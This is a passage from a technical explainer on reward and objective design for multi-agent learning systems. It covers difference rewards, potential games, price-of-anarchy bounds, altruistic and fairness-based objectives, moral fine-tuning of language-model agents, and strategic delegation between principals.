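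If cooperation were the default, the rewards would be 0 and −2, with the same ranking. In less regular games, the default affects how much noise from the other agents remains in the reward. Wolpert and Tumer found that, under fairly mild approximations, the best term to subtract is the average welfare over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how often it takes them. This term is hard to get right because those frequencies change as soon as the reward does. They worked around this by using an "average" action as the default, a blend of the agent's options that it could never choose.

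### An experiment with 168 agents

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the difference reward on a problem about a bar. Each week, 168 agents must each choose one of seven nights to go. A night with *y* visitors is worth *y* · *e*^(−*y*/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. The best plan is to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

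The agents kept a running estimate of each night's reward and favoured nights with higher estimates, exploring less over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared a team reward, a difference reward whose default was not attending, and a reward that divided each night's value equally among its visitors. By week 2,000 of a typical run, agents with the difference reward had reached the optimal plan, with an average welfare of 13.05, compared with 6.01 under the team reward and 3.25 under equal division. Agents with the team reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the optimum, more than 30 times as long as those with the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night had any value, they took five times as long.

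Equal division failed for a different reason. Each visitor receives *e*^(−*y*/6), which is higher on quieter nights, so agents leave the write-off night and spread out until every night has about 24 visitors. The whole week is then worth only about 3.1. Under the difference reward, an agent that joins six others lowers that night's value and earns about −0.03, while one that stays in the crowd of 132 on the write-off night earns almost exactly zero, so it has no reason to move. The equal shares add up exactly to the group's welfare, so a reward can have that seemingly sensible property and still lead agents to make the group worse off.

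The difference reward also needed less information, because it depended only on attendance on the night the agent chose, while the team reward depended on attendance on all seven nights.

### Potential games

A potential game has a single function of all agents' actions, called the potential. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward does. Under a team reward or a difference reward, the group's welfare is the potential.

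Suppose the agents take turns, and each switches only to an action that raises its own reward. Every switch raises the potential, so the group never returns to an earlier combination of actions. With finitely many combinations, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its action alone. The agents don't need to know each other's rewards or predict anything.

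The process does require agents to move one at a time. If 168 agents all respond at once to the same quiet night, they will overcrowd it. The order doesn't have to be fixed, though. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that the process also converges if the next agent to move is chosen at random.

Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with selfish payoffs, is also a potential game. Each switch to defection raises an agent's payoff by 1, so the number of defectors is a potential, and agents that improve their own payoffs reliably reach mutual defection, the worst outcome. The designer therefore needs to make the potential equal to welfare, or close enough to it.

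### How far from the best outcome the agents can settle

Even when welfare is the potential function, the agents may not reach its maximum. Wolpert (2003) notes in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that two agents might still improve on an equilibrium by changing their actions together.

This example is adapted from Marden and Roughgarden's *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*. Two drones watch sites, and watching a site twice adds nothing. The first drone can reach site A, worth 99, or site B, worth 100. The second can reach B or site C, which is worth 1. The best plan sends the first drone to A and the second to B, for a total of 199. Now suppose the first is at B and the second is at C, for a total of 101. Under either a team reward or a difference reward, the first would lose 1 by moving to A, and the second would lose 1 by moving to B, which the first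 already covers, so neither drone has an incentive to move alone.

With equal shares, the second drone would earn 50 by joining the first at B, and the first would then do better at A. But equal shares can also fail, even without the overcrowding that made them fail in the bar example. Suppose ten drones can all reach one site worth 10 and nine sites worth slightly less than 1 each. If all ten are at the big site, each gets a share of 1, which is more than it would get by moving to a smaller site. They all stay and collect 10 out of a possible total of almost 19.

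Researchers compare such rules by their price of anarchy, which is the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, in the worst case over a family of problems. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) report that difference rewards in which the default is to stay out have a price of anarchy of one half for a family that includes the drone example. They also showed how to find the rule with the best guarantee by solving a modest linear programme.

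Paccagnan and Marden proved that the best rule guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, when a site counts only once however many agents cover it. With many agents, the linear programme produces a rule that gives an agent the full value of a site it covers alone, about 42 per cent each if two cover it and about 25 per cent each if three do. A 42 per cent share is enough for the second drone to join the first at B. In the case with ten drones, each would get only about 0.64 at the crowded site, so some would leave.

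The rule with this stronger guarantee can lead agents away from the best outcome. If two drones choose between a site worth 100 and one worth 40, the rule gives a drone 42 for joining the other at the first site, so both go there and the group gets 100. Under the difference reward, the second drone would get nothing for joining the first, so it would go to the other site and the group would get 140. A designer has to decide whether to protect against the worst equilibrium or make the best outcome stable. Some learning rules tend to find the best equilibrium, but Marden and Roughgarden warn that the time they need is generally either unknown or exponential in the size of the game.

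### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Some ways of dividing welfare leave the agents with no equilibrium, or stable combination of actions. In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) asked which rules always produce an equilibrium, whatever resources exist and whatever choices each agent has. Their answer centres on the Shapley value, a classic formula for dividing a joint gain. An agent's Shapley value is the welfare its arrival at a resource adds, averaged over every order in which the resource's users could have arrived. For interchangeable agents, this is an equal share.

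Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that a rule guarantees an equilibrium only if it is equivalent to a weighted Shapley value, possibly calculated from a welfare function other than the true one. Weighted difference rewards are another way to write the same rules. All these rules produce potential games or weighted potential games, so a designer who wants a guaranteed equilibrium need only consider rules that produce such games.

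Shapley values can require far more computation than difference rewards. Calculating an agent's Shapley value in a group of ten distinct agents can require the welfare of all 1,024 groups they could form, while its difference reward requires only the welfare with and without the agent. But Shapley values always add up to the welfare generated, which is generally not true of difference rewards. For example, two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma receive difference rewards of 2 each, although their joint welfare is 6.

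Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, proved that no rule can ensure that the best allocation is an equilibrium if it relies on local information, scales to large systems and gives agents rewards that sum exactly to the welfare generated. A firm training its own agents has good reason to drop the last requirement, since nobody needs the rewards to match the welfare.

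### Estimating the counterfactual

To compute a difference reward, the designer must know the welfare function and what welfare would have been under the default action. In the bar problem, this takes a subtraction. In a game with many steps, an agent's action changes what others do later, so replacing it with the default action while holding the others' later actions fixed can give the wrong welfare.

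Suppose that, in Clean Up, the designer deletes one river cleaner's actions from the record of an episode but leaves everyone else's apples in place. The total doesn't change, so the cleaner's difference reward is 0. Each picker is credited with its own apples, so the difference rewards are the same as the selfish rewards. Wolpert and colleagues avoided this by applying the default to everything the agent's action influenced, which here includes the apples that others could pick because the river was clean. The altered record doesn't have to be something that could happen in the game, and the designer doesn't have to simulate the game again. But the designer must know, at least roughly, how far each agent's influence extends.

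With language models, a designer can often test how a team would have done without one agent's contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* removes that contribution, holds the others fixed and compares the outcomes. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and a Solver is right 60 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with a Thinker's help. The Thinker would then receive an average of 0.1 for helping and 0 for writing filler. Under a shared team reward, it would still receive an average of 0.6 for filler.

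The main obstacle is now the computation needed for the extra runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that replaces or removes individual messages and estimates how the result would have changed. The computation required grows with the number of messages and the length of the exchange. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* points to other ways of measuring influence, such as suppressing a model's attention to an earlier message to see how its next decision changes. But influence is only a rough substitute for credit, because a message can change a decision for the worse.

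Removing one agent at a time also undervalues duplicated work. If two agents find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn 0 and both may stop looking. Shapley values would split the credit between them, but computing them requires evaluating many more combinations. Little evidence yet shows which compromise works best for groups of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, covered 69 papers, only six of which concerned several agents.

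### When another principal controls one of the agents

Marden and Roughgarden contrasted utility design with mechanism design, the branch of economics that includes auctions. Difference rewards depend on the designer being able to choose each agent's objective. Utility designers can do this because their agents are programmable components, whereas an auctioneer has to discover what the bidders want.

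If a second principal takes over one of the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can retrain that agent to defect, which leaves the first principal with 0. The first agent's difference reward is still 2, the same as when both cooperated, so the defection doesn't show up in its training score. A team reward would at least drop from 6 to 4, but it would still favour cooperation.

The welfare function also becomes unreliable, because an organisation can count its own gains and losses but has to ask other principals for theirs. If a principal overstates how much it gains when another principal's agent cooperates, it raises that agent's difference reward for cooperating. This can make the agent cooperate even when doing so lowers total welfare.

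## Objectives that include altruism or fairness

A principal that controls only one agent can still decide how much weight the agent's objective gives to other agents' payoffs. Such an objective differs from the principal's payoff by design, but agents don't transfer rewards to each other as they would under reward exchange. Researchers have mostly borrowed these objectives from psychology and behavioural economics, where they describe people who give something up to help others or to avoid unequal outcomes.

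### A weight on the partner's payoff

The simplest of these objectives mixes the agent's own reward *r*ᵢ with its partner's reward *r*ⱼ:

*u*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*r*ᵢ + λ*r*ⱼ

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at λ = 1/2 it counts both rewards equally, and at λ = 1 it ignores its own. With λ up to 1/2, an agent sacrifices some of its own reward only if the total rises. Above 1/2, it may accept a lower total. At λ = 0.7, for example, it would give up 3 units of reward so that its partner gains 2. The experiments in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) used only the values 0 and 1/2.

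In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, which changes the agent's objective by 4λ − 1. An agent with λ above 1/4 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. This threshold corresponds to the self-interest level of 3/4, but reward exchange binds both agents, while a principal can adopt the altruistic objective alone. A partner that stays selfish will then defect, leaving the altruist's principal with a payoff of 0.

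One altruist can do much better in the Stag Hunt described earlier, where the agents each get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. A selfish agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. At λ = 1/4 that threshold drops to 12.5 per cent, and above λ = 1/3 cooperation is dominant. A selfish partner that learns this will cooperate too, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. Both principals end up with 4, although only one changed its agent's objective. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player Stag Hunts generally, raising either agent's λ enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to mutual cooperation.

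They then used policy-gradient learners to test how far the result extends. When five agents played Stag Hunts with their neighbours on a star-shaped network, making the central agent altruistic greatly raised the chance that the whole group cooperated. When every agent was linked to every other, one altruist had little influence. In a game where a project's success depended on the lowest effort among five agents, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were altruistic.

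In games on a small grid, the effect of one altruist depended on which outcomes agents came across by chance. In one game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, and a mature plant gave 2 points to both players. Agents that moved at random often came across mature plants, so if one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. In another game, a stag chased the nearer agent and hurt anyone who met it alone. The chased agent usually met it alone, so even an altruist learned to keep away from it. One altruist made little difference, and the objective encouraged the agents to protect each other only when both were altruistic.

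### Penalties for unequal rewards

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an objective that penalises inequality in either direction. For a group of *N* agents,

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when others have more than the agent, and the second, weighted by β, when they have less. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simplified models of envy and guilt.

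In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector's objective is worth 4 − 4β. If β is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so the guilt penalty removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Neither penalty gives the agent a reason to cooperate with a defector. Cooperating alone is worth −4α, while mutual defection is worth 1 because equal payoffs incur no penalty. Inequity aversion with β above 1/4 therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria.

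In Markov games, agents receive rewards at different times, so comparing rewards at each step would make an agent that has just picked an apple look rich at one step and poor at the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals of reward that gradually fade, and let each agent see everyone's total. They tried a range of weights and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The small β has more effect than its value suggests, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps. If the total faded by 2.5 per cent a step, one apple's contributions, summed over all steps, would come to 40 times its reward.

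Agents trained in groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest, an apple-picking game like Commons Harvest. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game, and each of the two penalties helped in a different game.

- With the guilt penalty, groups in Clean Up reached a high total reward, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty. In Harvest it helped a little, even when all five had it.
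- With the envy penalty, a single agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined agents that picked too much. The fines consumed a huge amount of the group's reward. In Clean Up the envy penalty did not help.

The difference probably arises because agents have to discover river cleaning. An agent penalized for being ahead can reduce the penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for others. A fine signals that something was wrong but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents only have to stop doing something, and they learn this from a well-timed fine.

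When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties, which seem to change an agent's values, work partly by solving a learning problem. They give the agent immediate feedback about damage that its own reward would reflect only much later.

### A target ratio between own and others' rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who want to be ahead, alongside prosocial people, who want the highest joint outcome, and altruists, who want the most for others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an objective by expressing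 the division of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *w* · |θ* − θ|

The angle is 0° if the agent has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others on average, and 90° if it has nothing. The designer chooses the target θ* and the weight *w*, which sets how large the penalty is for missing the target.

The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so mutual defection meets a target of 45° just as well as mutual cooperation does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with angles in radians, an agent with this target prefers cooperating with a cooperator once *w* exceeds about 1.27, but no value of *w* makes it cooperate with a defector. With a target of 90°, cooperation is dominant once *w* exceeds the same value.

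McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. They set *w* to 0.1 in Clean Up and 0.2 in HarvestPatch, the values that gave the highest total reward in trial runs with altruistic agents. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table gives the total reward and a measure of equality, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

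| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did barely better than selfish ones. This is unsurprising, because equal rewards meet the target even when they are low. In HarvestPatch, the agents' rewards were almost perfectly equal, but they still overharvested. Populations of pure altruists earned much more, but a few agents received most of the reward. Each agent's objective was to increase the others' rewards, so most agents stopped collecting and a minority specialised in receiving.

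McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity helps. The median agent's reward was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, by a factor of about 1.8 in HarvestPatch and 3.4 in Clean Up. However, they trained no uniform population with a target of 75°, so the mixed populations' success in Clean Up could come from their average target, which left each agent some interest in its own reward, rather than their diversity. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median reward in HarvestPatch if the average target was high, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

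### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism can leave one agent with everything, and fairness can be satisfied when nobody has anything. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula. (The paper went online in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference reference, and the methods it uses for comparison are from that period or earlier.) With λ again as the weight on the partner, the objective is

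*u*ᵢ = [(1 − λ)*r*ᵢ^ρ + λ*r*ⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, this is the plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards matters more. Suppose λ = 0.7 and two agents have 10 apples between them. At ρ = 1, an agent values an equal split at 5 and giving everything to its partner at 7, so it gives everything away. At ρ = 0.2, the equal split is still worth 5, but giving everything away is worth only 1.7.

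After a search, Wei and colleagues chose λ = 0.7 for both games, with ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up and 0.6 in Harvest. They applied the formula to estimates of future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past rewards. Most of their experiments involved only two agents. In a hard version of Clean Up, where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents cleaned regularly in nine runs out of ten with the combined objective. With a team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run and the other picked the apples. The pairs with the combined objective cleaned only slightly more in total than those with the team reward but earned 72 per cent more, and their equality score was 0.77 compared with 0.06. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six runs out of ten.

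In Clean Up, putting more weight on the partner in the formula increased the total amount of cleaning, and lowering ρ divided the work and the apples more evenly without changing the total much. In Harvest, the results depended mainly on altruism, and fairness had little effect. The Harvest comparison with other methods used a single random seed, the same for all of them, so it is weaker evidence than the ten runs in Clean Up.

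### Searching for the objective by evolution

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the form of the objective and found the weights by trial and error. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let an evolutionary search determine more of the objective. Each agent's training reward was its own reward plus the output of a very small neural network. The network's inputs were running totals of all five players' rewards, with older rewards counting for less. Agents learned to play within their lifetimes, while the search copied the more successful reward networks and altered them slightly.

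The outcome depended on the criterion used to select the reward networks. In one setup, each of the 50 agents had its own reward network, selected for that agent's own reward, and met partners at random. These networks evolved to be selfish. In Clean Up, the agents did no better than agents without a reward network, whose total reward was about 0. In Harvest, they did only moderately better.

Wang and colleagues found two ways around this problem. One was to match cooperative agents with each other, which requires a reliable signal of who is cooperative. The other was to separate the reward networks from the agents. All five players in an episode used the same reward network. The search selected reward networks by the group's total reward, but agents by their individual rewards. Groups trained this way did about as well as groups with hand-designed inequity aversion, even when players were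 matched at random.

The two games also produced different objectives. In Clean Up, it was enough to reward agents when other agents were rewarded. The network for Harvest had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a more complex preference that also discouraged overharvesting. A designer should therefore not expect one set of weights to work everywhere. The successful search also needed someone to impose a common objective on the whole group, so it suits a single designer better than separate principals.

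### Language models trained on moral rewards

Language models learn something about moral norms from their training data, but they don't reliably act on them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public-goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead built moral principles into the reward. They fine-tuned models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using utilitarian rewards in some runs and deontological rewards in others. A utilitarian reward depends on the consequences for everyone, much like a team reward. A deontological reward depends on whether an action obeys a rule, such as never defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. If a selfish partner keeps defecting,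 maximising the sum of payoffs in a single round still means cooperating, whereas that rule would allow the agent to defect.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) reasonably questions whether the second finding shows that the models had learned a general principle, because the training was long and the new games resembled the old one. The training also rewarded only the final choice and not the reasoning behind it, which makes it harder to tell why a model cooperated.

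A related method uses examples instead of rewards. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. One kind was selfish, and the other gave some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate one kind or the other. The calculations assumed fixed beliefs about how often other players cooperate, so a model trained this way might need new examples if it met a population that behaved differently.

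### How altruism can make the worst outcome worse

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that a group of agents that care about each other can do worse than a selfish group. They studied games in which each agent minimises its own cost plus a fraction κ of everyone else's. In these games, the price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, so a higher number is worse.

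This example is adapted from theirs. Two firms' agents share an old server that costs 3 a day, and each pays 1.5. A new server costs 1 a day and could serve both, so the total cost is lowest, at 1 a day, if both move. A selfish agent moves at once, because it would pay only 1 even if alone there. The other would then have to pay the full 3 for the old server, so it follows, and each pays 0.5.

Now suppose κ = 1/2. If an agent stays, it counts its own 1.5 plus half of its partner's 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If it moves alone, it pays 1 but leaves its partner to pay the whole 3, so it counts 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Because each agent counts the cost its move would impose on the other, both stay on the old server, and together they pay three times what they would if both moved.

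Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for games of this kind with *n* agents is *n*/(1 − κ). With two agents, it doubles from 2 to 4 as κ rises from 0 to 1/2, and it grows without bound as κ approaches 1. The effect of altruism differs between types of game.

| Type of game | Price of anarchy | Selfish agents | Fully altruistic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing: users of a facility split its cost | *n*/(1 − κ) | *n* | unlimited |
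| Linear congestion: delays grow in proportion to use | (5 + 4κ)/(2 + κ) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion: everyone picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + κ) | 1.33 | 1 |

In valid utility games, agents produce gains, for example by choosing sites to cover, and each addition is worth less the more the group already has. The ratio for these games is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. Altruism does not change the bound on this ratio, because two agents may still need to change their choices together to improve welfare, as in the example with two drones.

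In the symmetric singleton games, altruism improves the bound even if only some agents are altruistic. If half are fully altruistic and half selfish, the worst equilibrium has a total cost of at most 1.2 times the optimum. The improvement holds only if agents settle on fixed choices. If they randomise, some games have equilibria with almost twice the optimal cost, however altruistic the agents are.

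These are worst cases, but altruism improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium. With ten agents sharing costs, that guaranteed bound falls from 2.93 times the optimum to 1.96 as κ rises from 0 to 1/2. Altruism thus makes good outcomes more stable, but it can also stabilise bad ones. The worst-case bounds for cost sharing, linear congestion and valid utility games also cover regret-minimising agents, so a designer can't assume that learning will avoid the bad outcomes. In the server example, telling both agents to switch on the same day would solve the problem.

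### Exploitation by selfish partners

The main objection to altruistic objectives is that a selfish partner can exploit them, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and in Piche and colleagues' experiments with agents trained on the sum of rewards. Hughes and colleagues called their guilt-driven agents "quite exploitable" because they needed a group of mostly similar agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer agreed with this objection for social dilemmas, and added that even in a Stag Hunt an agent should be selfish if its partner won't adapt.

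One reply is to give agents a motive to punish. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can pay 1 to take 4 from its partner after seeing the result. If an envious agent with α = 5 cooperates and its partner defects, the agent has 0 and its partner has 4, which the agent values at −20. Imposing the fine leaves the agent with −1 and its partner with 0, which the agent values at −6, so it imposes the fine. The partner therefore gets 0 by defecting, compared with 3 by cooperating.

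The punishing agent doesn't have to promise anything, since its objective makes the fine its best choice. But its principal gets −1 in every round the partner defects, which is worse than being exploited without a fine. Fining makes up for this loss only if the partner learns from it. Agents must also be able to fine each other, and the problem must be one that fines can solve, as in Harvest but not in Clean Up.

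The other reply is to limit the losses with a fairness term. With Wei and colleagues' weights for Clean Up, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose partner cooperates values cooperating at 3 and defecting at almost nothing, so it cooperates. If its partner defects, it values cooperating at 0.67 and defecting at 1, so it defects too. A plain altruist with the same λ would value cooperating with a defector at 2.8 and would keep cooperating. The fairness term brings the principal's payoff back up to 1 once the agent has learned that its partner defects.

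This protection can keep agents from cooperating, because if each agent's best reply to defection is to defect, two agents that start out defecting have no reason to stop. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every objective either makes the agent cooperate with defectors, which leaves it open to exploitation, or leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium between agents that share the objective. Wei and colleagues didn't test their agents against selfish partners, and they noted that the agents tended not to punish free riders.

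All these objectives also depend on knowing what other agents earn. Wang and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of other agents' rewards and acknowledged that real systems usually lack it. Separate principals may also misreport their earnings. If one understates its earnings, an inequity-averse agent will make concessions to it because it appears poor.

### When only some agents adopt the objective

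In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) designed an objective that needs only public information and studied what happens when only some households adopt it. Their agents decide when to run household appliances. In the simplified version, two households prefer the same time. If both use it, each loses 1 to congestion. If one moves, it loses 1 + *p* to inconvenience and the other loses nothing. If both move to the same alternative time, each loses 2 + *p*.

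When *p* is between 0 and 1, staying at the preferred time is the dominant strategy, but the total cost is lower if one household moves. At *p* = 0.5, households that take turns moving have an average daily cost of 0.75 instead of 1.

Perera and colleagues added a bonus to the agent's objective. The agent receives it only if it passed up its cheapest option and both its own costs and everyone else's are still below their recent averages. The bonus therefore rewards mutual cooperation rather than sacrifice alone. The agent can check these conditions using prices and total demand, without asking other households about their preferences.

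The team simulated populations in which more successful strategies become more common, using three strategies for the repeated game. One always stays at the preferred time. The other two copy the partner's last move, but one begins by staying and the other by moving. When the chance of another round was 51 per cent, households without the bonus mostly ended up staying at the preferred time, while those with it learned to take turns. At 95 per cent, many households learned to take turns even without the bonus.

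When only one population had the bonus, both paid less than if neither had it. But the non-adopters gained more than the adopters when the chance of another round was low, because adopters were more likely to make the first concession. By Perera and colleagues' formulas, with *p* = 0.5 and a 51 per cent chance of another round, the household that moves first pays an average of 0.99, barely less than the 1 it would pay without cooperation, while its partner pays 0.51. At 95 per cent, they pay 0.77 and 0.73.

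Perera and colleagues concluded that a household benefits from adopting the bonus whether or not others adopt it, but this depends on the non-adopters being willing to learn. Against a household that never moves, an adopter that begins with a concession and then copies its partner loses about 1.25 at the lower chance of another round and 1.03 at the higher one. This loss is limited to one concession, so it is far smaller than an unconditional altruist's. The results for partial adoption come from the simplified game, and the team tested the bonus on reinforcement-learning agents only with two households that had one or two appliances each.

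## Separate designers: which objective each would choose for its own agent

When separate principals each choose an objective for their own agent, economists call it strategic delegation and study it as a two-stage game. The principals first choose the objectives, then the agents play the underlying game according to them, and the principals receive their ordinary payoffs. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, Merzoni (2008) explains that a principal whose agent has different preferences is committed to actions the principal would not take itself, and that this can change what the other players do.

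### Three objectives in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each principal in the running Prisoner's Dilemma has three objectives to choose from, and everyone can see both choices before the agents act.

- A selfish agent maximises its principal's payoff, so it always defects.
- An altruist always cooperates.
- A matcher prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector.

A designer can build a matcher by subtracting 2 from the agent's score whenever it defects against a cooperator, which leaves it with 2 instead of 4. An inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight of 1/2 and no envy has the same scores.

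The table gives the principals' payoffs, assuming that two matchers settle on cooperation.

| | Selfish | Altruist | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Altruist | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Matcher | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If one principal chooses an altruist, the other does best with a selfish agent, which gets it 4 instead of the 3 it would get with any other agent. Two matchers are an equilibrium, since a principal that switched to a selfish agent would drop from 3 to 1. Two selfish agents are also an equilibrium, but a principal that switched to a matcher would lose nothing. A principal never does worse with a matcher than with an altruist, and if no principal uses an altruist, it never does worse with a matcher than with a selfish agent either.

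The good equilibrium depends on the matchers reliably finding cooperation, because mutual defection is also stable between them. If they sometimes settled on mutual defection, a principal facing a matcher would do better with an altruist, which gets 3 for certain. The other principal would then have a reason to switch to a selfish agent.

The matcher's advantage disappears if neither side can see the other's objective. Suppose both principals announce matchers, and one secretly installs a selfish agent. The other agent still expects a matcher and cooperates, so the cheating principal gets 4. Both principals have this temptation and know the other does too, so both install selfish agents and get 1 each. But observability doesn't have to be perfect. If the other side discovers the switch before play with probability *q*, the cheating principal gets 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 3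 once *q* exceeds 1/3.

### What observable contracts can achieve

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved a much more general result. In their model, each principal signs a contract that sets its agent's pay, and the contracts are common knowledge. They proved that every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. In such an equilibrium, the agents also respond optimally to contracts that no one expected.

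The theorem requires that the principals cannot secretly change the contracts. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, note that it also assumes separable utility, meaning that the value of money to a player doesn't depend on the actions taken. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, describe it as a partial result for a special class of games. Some restriction is necessary. The outcome (4, 0) in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto optimal, but a principal can guarantee itself at least 1 by choosing a selfish agent, so no equilibrium can leave a principal with 0.

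Merzoni describes the contracts behind the proof as pay that depends on the principal's payoff up to a target and stays flat above it. The target is the payoff the principal gets when the joint payoff is highest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent could count its principal's payoff up to 3 and ignore anything above that. It then gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, but still prefers to defect against a defector.

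The flat part also protects the principal from partial defection. The matcher built above lacks this protection because it scores more by cooperating as long as its partner cooperates more than half the time. A rival principal could therefore choose an objective that makes its agent defect slightly less than half the time, and get almost 3.5. An agent with a target of 3 defects if it expects even occasional defection, so a rival can't get more than 3 from it, whatever objective the rival chooses.

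In this game, target contracts alone don't make cooperation the only equilibrium. Two agents with target contracts might both defect, and it is still an equilibrium for both principals to choose selfish agents. Assuming that agents with several equilibria choose the one they both prefer would rule out the first possibility. The second would be ruled out by also assuming that principals discard a contract if an alternative does at least as well against every contract still in use and better against some. If only selfish and target contracts are available, a principal gets 1 with either contract against a selfish agent, but 3 with a target contract and 1 with a selfish one against an agent with a target contract. Both principals therefore choose the target contract.

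Merzoni objects that the theorem would fail under moral hazard, which arises when agents have their own reasons to prefer some actions and principals can't fully control the choice. An agent on a flat contract earns the same for many actions, so even a slight private disadvantage to cooperating would lead it to defect.

Learning agents have a similar problem with a flat objective. With *x* and *y* again as the agent's and its partner's probabilities of cooperating, the agent's expected score under a target of 3 is

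3*y* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

and its slope with respect to *x* is −(1 − *y*). The slope is never positive, so a policy-gradient learner never becomes more cooperative, and it becomes less so whenever its partner sometimes defects. Two such learners slide into mutual defection. For the matcher, the slope is 2*y* − 1, so cooperation grows if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

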